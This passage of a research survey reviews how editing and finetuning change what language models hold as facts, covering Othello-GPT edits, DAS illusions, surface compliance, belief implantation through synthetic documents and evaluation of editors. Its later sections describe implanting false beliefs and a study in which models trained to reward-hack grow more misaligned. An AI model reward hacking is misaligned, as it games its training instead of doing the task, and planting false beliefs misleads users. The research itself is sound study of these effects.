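With linear directions, an edit no longer needs gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at each layer. Flipping a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it reduced the average from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model seems to use this information too, though the edit worked less well.

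### Where the board is not the whole story

From about mid-game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. In those cases, the predictions can't initially have come from the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the model appears to have more than one way to predict legal moves.

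Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time in their own eight-layer model. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although a probe could decode the board there with 99.5% accuracy, probably because the model had already used the board by then. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers to change the predictions, perhaps because the output of earlier layers still carries the old board and later layers can use it. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network never uses a property.

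The similarity between two directions is an unreliable guide to whether they function alike. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several versions of Othello's rules at once. Directions from the classic game edited boards in a variant about as well as the variant's own directions, though the two sets were only moderately similar.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the original experiments support the claim that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. This is narrower than the conclusion some people drew, that language models understand the world, but it is still stronger than any comparable claim about most edited facts.

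The difference comes partly from how the edits work. In Othello, the editor changed the activation until the probe's output matched a new board, without using the list of legal moves, so the model's predicted moves afterward were independent evidence. After ROME's edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the answer "English" reveals little, because ROME optimized the edit to produce that word. Independent evidence would have to come from the edit's other consequences, but no program can list everything that would follow if Darrieux had grown up speaking English, whereas an Othello program can list the legal moves for any board, even one that could not arise in a game.

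### Sentence structure or word order?

Grammar is one part of ordinary language where rules determine the right output. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that tracked only which words occur together could not turn each sentence into the correct passive. To do that, a model has to encode which noun is the subject and which is the object.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how models do this. They assumed that an activation is approximately a sum of words, each combined with its role in the sentence:

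$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as "subject noun". The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "cats" as subject gets a different code from "cats" as object. They fitted $W$, $b$ and the vectors to a model's activations. To move a word to a new role, they subtracted its code for the old role and added its code for the new one. Unlike DAS, this procedure does not train the edit to produce the desired output.

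They tested 31 types of edit in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 examples of each, on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks. The edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, edits successfully moved an adjective from the object to the subject 98.0% of the time, and a whole relative clause 95.8% of the time.

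GPT-OSS also encodes a word at the positions of later words, so these edits changed many activations at once. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the activations at the word itself, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often.

An edit that seems to move an adjective to a new role might only be moving it to a new place in the word order. To check, they used pairs of sentences such as these:

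- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, the edit should make the librarian popular instead of the tutor, which moves "popular" from fifth to eighth place. But the roles are different. In the sentence where the tutor is part of the subject phrase, the adjective has to move to the object. In the other sentence, it has to move from the object to a phrase that describes the object. If the edits encoded only word order, the edit made for one sentence should work just as well on the other. The results for each pair were:

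| Task | Phrase in the sentence | Direction of move | With its own edit | With the other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional | Later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Passive | Prepositional | Earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Present tense | Prepositional | Later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
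| Present tense | Prepositional | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

The wrong edit succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of the 16 cases, which is strong evidence that these edits follow sentence structure. In the other four cases, which all involve relative clauses, the wrong edit worked 38% to 61% of the time. Structure alone can't explain that, so the edits probably also carry some information about word order.

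Word order mattered more at the full stop, where a model can gather information about the whole sentence. In all seven language models they tested, McCoy and colleagues could reproduce the activations there better with roles based on word position than with grammatical roles. This held even when they trained a network to output a grammatical analysis from the activations. So whether an edit to "the subject" makes sense may depend on which activations one edits. The sentences came from fixed grammars, and the researchers chose the possible roles in advance, so the method would miss any structure that nobody had proposed.

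### Dormant pathways

A swap can change the output as predicted without involving the mechanism the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 against methods such as DAS that search for a direction to swap.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$. It is $(1, 0)$ for inputs of class A and $(-1, 0)$ for inputs of class B. The next layer does not use $p$. A positive $q$ would push the output towards A and a negative $q$ towards B, but $q$ is zero for every real input. The network classifies inputs through a different pathway. Swapping either number between inputs therefore has no effect on the output, because $p$ is not used and $q$ is always the same.

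Replacing A's component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ with B's turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$, which pushes the output towards B. The reverse swap turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, which pushes the output towards A. A search for a direction that controls the output would therefore find the diagonal, although it plays no part in the network's decisions. The swap turns the difference in $p$ between A and B into a change in $q$, which activates the otherwise dormant pathway.

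The following year, several developers of DAS, including Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, replied that this definition of an illusion also covers good explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated the method. A small change to the example shows how a good explanation can look like an illusion. If class A is $(1, 1)$ and class B is $(-1, -1)$, the diagonal is the natural direction for the class and $q$ does affect the output, but half of that direction still lies along $p$, which the next layer ignores.

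So an ignored part doesn't discredit a direction if the swap still works without that part. Swapping $q$ alone still reverses the effect on the output in the changed example, but does nothing in the original.

### Activations the network never produces

In the dormant case, the swap created an activation, $(0, -1)$, that no real input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that such divergence from real activations is common, occurring with edits along an average difference, sparse autoencoders and DAS.

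Combining coordinates from two activations can produce a point outside the region their class occupies, even when both inputs are ordinary members of that class. Suppose the class's activations fill a circle of radius $r$, with one at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

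Some divergence is harmless. A change that lies entirely in directions the next layer ignores doesn't affect that layer's output. And if a later layer responds only to whether a value is positive, it doesn't matter that an edit makes the value unusually large.

For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that assigns an input to class A if three units add up to more than zero. They then edited class B inputs by adding the average difference between the two classes:

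| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

As intended, the edit makes the network classify both B inputs as A. But for one of them it works through unit 3, which no real input of either class activates, so that result is no evidence of how the network normally recognizes A.

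Such an edit can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, the output also depends on a context value. When that value is below 0.75, the edited input still gives class A. When it is between 0.75 and 1, the edited input gives a third class, C, which real inputs never produce in that range. The edit would therefore look successful in an experiment that used only context values below 0.75.

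As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average real activations that have the same values of the causal variables as the edited activation should have, and penalize the distance from this average $h_{\text{CL}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a simulated network, a version restricted to the relevant directions cut measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and worked better on a group of classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues have tested this version only in simple simulations, and they warn that an edit that stays closer to real activations may still use hidden pathways. They have no general rule for telling harmful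 divergence from harmless, because that depends on what the researcher claims. They recommend reporting any divergence that later layers could respond to and testing edits in varied contexts.

The Othello edits may well push activations outside their normal range too. *MetaOthello* acknowledges that editing every layer may be excessive. But an accidental pathway would have to produce almost exactly the right set of legal moves for thousands of different boards, which is much less likely than accidentally reversing a choice between two classes.

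### When the mapping does the work

A flexible enough change of coordinates can find almost any variable in a network. Suppose a network adds $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we describe its raw input by $S = a + b$, $b$ and $c$ instead of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Setting $S$ to 9 in the base input (1, 2, 3), with $b$ and $c$ fixed, changes $a$ to 7, and the network then outputs 12, as the causal model predicts. The edit succeeds even though the network has not yet added anything, because the change of coordinates did the addition.

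A linear mapping can do this only for simple sums, but a nonlinear one could also calculate whether two shapes match, or where the discs are on an Othello board. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can align any causal model with a neural network. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had a similar worry. They argued that if any mapping counts, simple theories of computation imply that almost any physical system implements almost any program.

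Geiger and colleagues accept that any claim about what a network computes depends on which mappings one allows. Most researchers allow only linear ones, partly because later layers can easily read linear information. That restriction strengthens the Othello result. The board is not a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe can't work out the captures from a plain list of moves. But the restriction might also hide real variables, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a nonlinear form. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

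They suggest judging a mapping by how well it predicts and generalizes. McCoy and colleagues ran such a test by fitting their approximation to data that lacked certain combinations of words and roles. In GPT-OSS, the approximation still handled sentences with the missing combinations far better than chance, except in arithmetic. A mapping that only stored a separate code for each word in each role would have had no code for the missing combinations.

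## Does an edited model hold the new fact, or only repeat it?

Researchers mostly judge from behaviour whether a model holds a new fact, because few edited facts have consequences as easy to list as Othello's legal moves. Someone who knows who discovered an asteroid can name the discoverer, pick the name from a list, and give the same answer after another astronomer is mentioned. A language model may do one of these and fail at the others.

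### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, using zsRE questions that the model had answered incorrectly. They kept only questions where the model wrote a passage supporting its answer and gave the same answer again after reading the passage. For the asteroid 14 Irene, the edit replaces "Aubert" with "John Russell Hind". They then showed the edited model the old and new answers as options and asked for the letter of the better one. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model gives the new answer when generating freely but doesn't choose it from the options.

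The models produced or chose the new answer this often:

| Method | Free answers | Two options | Two options, after a passage for the old answer | Two options, after a passage for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

After RLEdit, the model produced the new answer in 72.5% of cases but chose it from two options in only 41.9%. At least 30.6% of the edits must therefore be surface compliance, where the model produces the new answer but does not choose it. For UltraEdit, the minimum is 21.2%. After AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer about as often as it produced it, and the totals are consistent with a surface compliance rate anywhere from 0 to 20.6%. Gu and colleagues call surface compliance pervasive, but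 their two-option results clearly establish it only for RLEdit and UltraEdit.

Part of RLEdit's gap comes from how the free answers were scored. The figures in the table count exact matches. When another language model judged the answers instead, it accepted only 58.9% of RLEdit's, which leaves a gap of 17 points. UltraEdit's gap hardly changes under this scoring.

AlphaEdit may have done better because it changed earlier layers (4 to 8) than the other two editors, which changed layers between 11 and 24. In the finetuning experiments by Zhang, Li and Wu, answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the network. This explanation is only a guess, though, because the three editors differ in many other ways.

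The passages had a large effect on every model. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit almost never chose the new one. But the instructions told the model to use the information provided, and the unedited model gave up its own firm but wrong answers just as readily when a passage supported the correct one. Following a passage therefore doesn't distinguish edited facts from original ones. A passage supporting another false answer, which was not among the options, is more informative. It gave no support to the old answer, yet it reduced how often the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer from 79.4% to 53.6%, while the unedited model's rate hardly changed (33.7% to 31.5%).

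Gu and colleagues also ran the test with "uncertain" as a third option. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit had chosen the new answer slightly more often than the unedited model did in the two-option test, but with the third option available, they chose it less often than the unedited model did and chose "uncertain" much more often.

### Editing the same fact again

Some facts change more than once, so an editor should be able to replace an answer it has already replaced. Gu and colleagues tested this in three rounds. They first put in the correct answers, then edited the same 1,000 facts to false answers (the discoverer of 14 Irene became Karl Ludwig Harding), and finally put the correct answers back. The edited models chose the current target in this share of two-option questions:

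| Method | Correct answers | False answers | Correct answers again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

AlphaEdit scored more than 22 points lower in the last round than in the first, although the targets were the same. Gu and colleagues think the conflicting edits left residues in the weights. The number of edits could also explain the drop. The model had received 3,000 by then, and AlphaEdit becomes less effective as edits accumulate, even when they concern different facts. Replacing the middle round with edits to unrelated facts would help separate these explanations.

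The very low scores for RLEdit and UltraEdit in the middle round are harder to interpret. The targets in that round were false, and the unedited model may have scored lower on them than on correct answers, so its 33.7% for correct answers isn't the right baseline.

### Accepting both answers

A forced choice can't reveal that a model accepts both answers. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for this in *The Future of Facts*, using 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They finetuned eight open models on ten wordings of each fact, then continued training on the same sentences with each fact's answer replaced. They then asked the models open questions and questions about whether a given answer was correct, neither of which appeared in training.

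After the update, the models almost always gave the new answer to an open question. But when asked about each answer separately, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state and point out that nothing in the training text had denied the old answer. Confirming both may be reasonable in some cases. For example, a disease can have two cures, so text about another cure doesn't rule out the first. But for a relation that allows only one answer at a time, such as a country's capital, confirming both is a contradiction.

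Commercial models show a milder version of the pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected a random wrong song from the top ten more reliably than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. This difference was mostly gone for songs that had held it five weeks earlier or later. The models may just have confused neighbouring dates, which is a different error from treating an outdated answer as current.

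The same experiments suggest that producing an answer and judging whether one is correct are separate abilities. During finetuning, the open models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated text, they lost the ability to produce the answer before they lost the ability to recognize it. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for basketball games from around 2013 half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

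Surface compliance is the opposite pattern, since the model produces an answer that it doesn't choose. The training objective may explain the difference. Weight editors are designed to make a model answer a particular question with the target words, whereas Davidson and colleagues trained their models on several ordinary sentences about each fact.

### Is multiple choice a fair test?

One objection to the results of Gu and colleagues is that multiple choice is a poor test of belief. The model has to connect an answer to a letter, and small changes in the question may affect which letter it picks. Their checks on the unedited model partly support this. Across three wordings of the two-option question, the model chose the correct answer 40.7% of the time when that answer came first and 38.4% when it came second, compared with 33.7% in the main test. The order of the answers made little difference,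 but changing the wording could affect the score as much as editing with UltraEdit did.

More strangely, adding the "uncertain" option raised the share of correct choices to about 50%. Someone with a settled opinion shouldn't choose an answer more often because another option was added. An irrelevant passage in the prompt also cut the unedited model's two-option score from 33.7% to 17.6%. These choices clearly depend on more than a stable belief about the answer.

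Still, the objection doesn't fully explain the low scores. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer in 79.4% of cases under the same format, so the format doesn't prevent a model of this size from using edited facts. If the other edited models had picked letters at random, they would have scored about 50%, but they scored close to the unedited model. Their low scores are good evidence that these edits don't carry over from producing an answer to choosing one. They are weaker evidence that the model still holds the old answer, especially since a model that treats both as correct may choose either for trivial reasons.

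### When old answers return

An old answer can also return without any passage arguing for it. After a ROME edit that makes Donald Trump the US president, Llama 3 8B answers "Donald Trump" to a plain prompt. If the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president, the model completes the same sentence with "Joe Biden". Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call such edits superficial. They put three kinds of text in front of the usual prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that mentions the old fact. On a set of CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B then returned to the old answer this often:

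| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

With the plain prompt, all four methods had an efficacy above 98%.

Xie and colleagues measured these rates only on prompts that had already brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so the rates across all edits must be lower. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select the prompts, but it still did worst with summaries and repetition, so it is probably at least as vulnerable as the others to these two kinds of text. Larger models had the same problem, with MEMIT's rates on Qwen2.5 14B between 66% and 79%.

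Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to two places in the network. In the early layers, the added text slowed the build-up of the new answer at the last token of the subject's name, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. Later, attention heads added the old answer at the end of the prompt. Switching off the most active of these heads after ROME edits to Llama 3 8B lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

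They conclude that these heads encode the original knowledge. But the added text usually contains the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt. Repeating "Apple" ten times before a sentence about Tim Cook's employer could make a model more likely to answer "Apple" even if it had never learned where Cook works. To show that edited facts are especially fragile, researchers would also have to put wrong answers before prompts about unedited facts and count how often the model repeats them.

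### Recovering old facts from edited weights

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found stronger evidence that old facts survive, using prompts that don't contain the old answer. They looked for the entries of the edited matrix that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on. Their tool was a mask $K$, a matrix of zeros and ones, which they multiplied entry by entry with the edited matrix $\hat{W}$:

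$$\hat{W} \odot K$$

A zero in the mask removes the corresponding weight. The mask was trained to make the old answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. The same mask had to work for 3,000 different edits.

Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. Across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited matrix made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of these edits. In 60% to 78%, the model's most probable next word was the same as before editing. A mask shared by all edits can't store the individual answers to facts it was not trained on, so the edited model must still have contained most of the old answers.

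A ROME edit adds an update to one matrix, so anyone who has the update can subtract it and recover the original model exactly. The other layers don't change, and they may also hold information about the old fact. The new result is that someone can undo most edits without knowing which facts the edits changed.

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of erasing them. They say an edit adds an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, and attention in later layers passes it on so strongly that it outweighs the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for facts edited with ROME. Applying a mask reduced the excess attention but left most of the feed-forward contributions unchanged. When they kept the mask on while making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Because some edits still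 succeeded, their claim that the mechanism is necessary is too strong. They did not test AlphaEdit.

### Measuring the depth of a belief

If an edit leaves the old fact in place, the question is how well the new one holds up against it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false facts, which they sorted into four classes by how plausible they were:

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model has learned |
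|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science |

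The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they split a description of an imagined world where the fact is true into short statements that the editor can handle. The third method, SDF, trained the model on synthetic documents. They measured belief depth by how widely the model used the fact, how well it kept to the fact when challenged, and how it represented the fact internally.

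One study tested how widely a model used an implanted fact by giving it tasks that didn't mention the fact. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when asked about safety rules in a commercial bakery. Another language model judged whether each response matched the false fact or the true one, and the study excluded unclear responses. Prompted models and SDF models mostly acted on the implanted facts, with egregious facts the main exception. AlphaEdit often implanted one detail without the related ones.

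The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it was designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. One claim was that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. Giving the editor only "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but the extra words in the full sentence make the key less distinct. Adding rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The results therefore apply to detailed narratives and don't contradict AlphaEdit's better performance on the simple facts used by Gu and colleagues.

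High scores for events after the training data ends also need careful interpretation. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, and the false version was often that nothing had happened. Many of these false versions were already plausible to the unedited model.

### Beliefs under challenge

Slocum and colleagues tested whether prompted and SDF models would keep affirming an implanted fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often stopped affirming the fact. SDF models usually continued to affirm it, and some argued for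 it by citing details from the invented world. SDF produced much weaker belief in egregious facts.

To test whether a model could pass the easier tests by pretending, Slocum and colleagues gave an ordinary model the description of the false world and told it to act as if the description were true. The model scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but its score fell sharply when they told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. This result is a reason to distrust high multiple-choice scores as well as low ones. SDF models kept most of their belief under the same instruction, which suggests that they were not pretending.

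The tests sometimes gave conflicting results for the same model. After SDF on the false law of gravity, the model used an inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it marked the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether this model believed the law depends on which test one takes as the measure of belief.

Slocum and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on six false facts and got it to reason for longer in four different ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of these consistently reduced its belief in the false facts. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. This is a weak test, however, because the models rarely reversed a conclusion they had stated early in their reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe.

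### Why two kinds of probe disagree

All of these tests measure behaviour, and a model that goes along with a claim can behave like one that believes it. Sutradhar and Roger measured only changes in behaviour for facts about their model's own situation, so they don't claim that the model believes those facts. Slocum and colleagues looked inside the network with two kinds of linear probe, and the results seem to conflict.

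They trained the standard probe on layer 35 activations from the edited 70B model to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to pairs of statements about an implanted fact. After prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false, again with exceptions among egregious facts.

The researchers trained the adversarial probe on the implanted facts themselves. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. Each time, they trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most implanted falsehoods as false, whichever method was used to implant them. The exceptions were plausible facts implanted with SDF: all five about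 events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

Both results can be right because the probes answer different questions. Suppose that an activation has a component $t$ that separates true from false in ordinary knowledge, and another component $m$ that is nonzero only for implanted falsehoods. In this invented example, a positive score means "true":

| Statement | $t$ | $m$ | Standard probe, $t$ | Adversarial probe, $t - 2m$ |
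|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, false | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted, true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Implanted, false | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The standard probe was trained without implanted falsehoods, so $m$ did not help it classify its training data. The adversarial probe could use any difference between the two groups, and $t - 2m$ classifies all four kinds of statement correctly. If $m$ were also zero for implanted falsehoods, no linear probe could distinguish them from true statements.

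$m$ could be a sign that the model doubts the fact, but it could also be a trace of the documents the model trained on. The implanted true facts help to rule out a probe that only detects synthetic text, and without them the probe caught more of the false facts about earlier events. But the probe could still be detecting some other difference between the documents for true facts and those for false ones. Using a sparse autoencoder, Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The model might retain a trace of that surprise and still believe the fact, as a person can.

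The standard probe isn't conclusive either. It classified facts supplied in a prompt as true, even though prompted models often gave those facts up when challenged.

### Later training as a test

A belief should also affect what a model learns next, just as people draw different lessons from the same experience depending on what they already think. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) applies this test to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Earlier work found that telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable can stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

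Jose and Stastny asked whether an implanted belief with the same content would have the same protective effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The trained model passed behavioural tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues by expressing the belief when asked, using it in related tasks and keeping to it in debates. It also judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

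They then trained the model that had received the documents on coding problems that rewarded cheating, without the protective prompt. It became more misaligned than models that had received neither the documents nor the prompt, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five. With the prompt, the original model learned to cheat just as thoroughly, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

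The failure could mean that SDF never affects later learning, so Jose and Stastny ran a positive control with a link that the model had not already learned. About 19,000 documents described models that cheat as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. The model gave consequentialist reasons much more often after both these documents and the same kind of training, but not after either one alone.

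Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association that shapes later learning, but that the amount they used could not override an existing one. Pretraining had presumably taught the model to connect cheating with bad behaviour in general. They suggest the documents may have strengthened this connection, which would explain why the misalignment got worse.

The evidence comes from one model and one training environment, and more documents or full finetuning might have worked better. The documents had already raised misalignment on one of the tests before the model learned to cheat, although the main result was similar without that test. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the distinction between new and old associations is a simplification, since the documents were also meant to create a new link between cheating and being helpful.

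Apart from any difference in depth, the prompt and the belief differ in how long they last. The prompt is removed after training, so the model can learn to cheat only when a prompt allows it. A belief implanted by SDF is still present during the tests for misalignment, so it could protect the model less than the prompt does even if the model holds it deeply. Keeping the prompt in place during those tests would help show whether the weaker protection comes from the belief being shallow or from it persisting after training.

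## Do edits make a model more accurate overall?

An edit makes a model more accurate only if the correction works in ordinary use and breaks fewer answers than it fixes. Most editing studies don't test either condition on mistakes the model actually made. Two benchmarks come closer because they start from questions the model had answered wrongly.

### Correcting real mistakes

Popular editing datasets include many facts that a model already gets right. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* found that Llama 2 7B, before any edit, correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three such datasets. A score near 100% after editing is therefore weak evidence that an editing method can correct errors. The researchers built their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, from each model's mistakes. They took 143,557 facts on 26 topics from Wikidata, removed those with more than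 one right answer, and turned the rest into questions for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model got more than 12,000 of them wrong. For example, a model might name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki held the post when they built the benchmark in 2024. They sampled about 2,000 mistakes per model and tried to correct them with seven editing methods.

FT-M, which finetunes a single feed-forward layer on the target answer, had scored almost 100% on the three older datasets, but it corrected only about 60% of the mistakes in Llama 2 and Mistral. GRACE, which stores replacement activations in a codebook, corrected the most, followed by putting the new fact in the prompt. But when the researchers asked for the same fact in another form, such as a yes-or-no question, the models edited with GRACE did worse than the unedited ones. The unedited models had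 answered some of these questions correctly, so an edit can break right answers about the fact it is meant to correct.

The researchers also asked other questions about the same subjects, such as who runs OpenAI. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, every editing method except FT-M and the prompt left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. Some answers may have changed from wrong to right, so the share that changed doesn't directly measure lost accuracy.

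*The Mirage of Model Editing* used more ordinary questions. Its benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. The researchers edited only questions that a model had answered wrongly, which left more than 10,000 for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 2 7B, the six methods corrected this share of the errors:

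| Method | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% |
| ROME | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% |
| WISE | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 1.2% |

The average is 38.5%. When the researchers scored the same six methods in the way that editing papers usually do, the average was 96.8%.

### Where the near-perfect scores came from

Harder questions explain little of this gap. Across the three models, realistic scoring lowered the average from about 96% to 39% on QAEdit, but it also lowered the average to 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact.

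The usual test differs from ordinary use in four ways. The prompt is exactly the one used for the edit, with no instructions around it. The tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer (teacher forcing). The tester also cuts the output to the length of the target, so nobody sees what the model would have written next. And the score gives partial credit for each matching token. The researchers changed these conditions separately on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above:

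| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

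ROME's score fell 43 points in all. Removing teacher forcing lowered it by 8 points, and letting the edited model finish its answer lowered it by another 23. For every method except GRACE, these two changes account for between 68% and 78% of the total drop. It makes sense to count them together, as the published abstract of *The Mirage of Model Editing* does, because a tester who supplies the correct words also reveals the answer's length.

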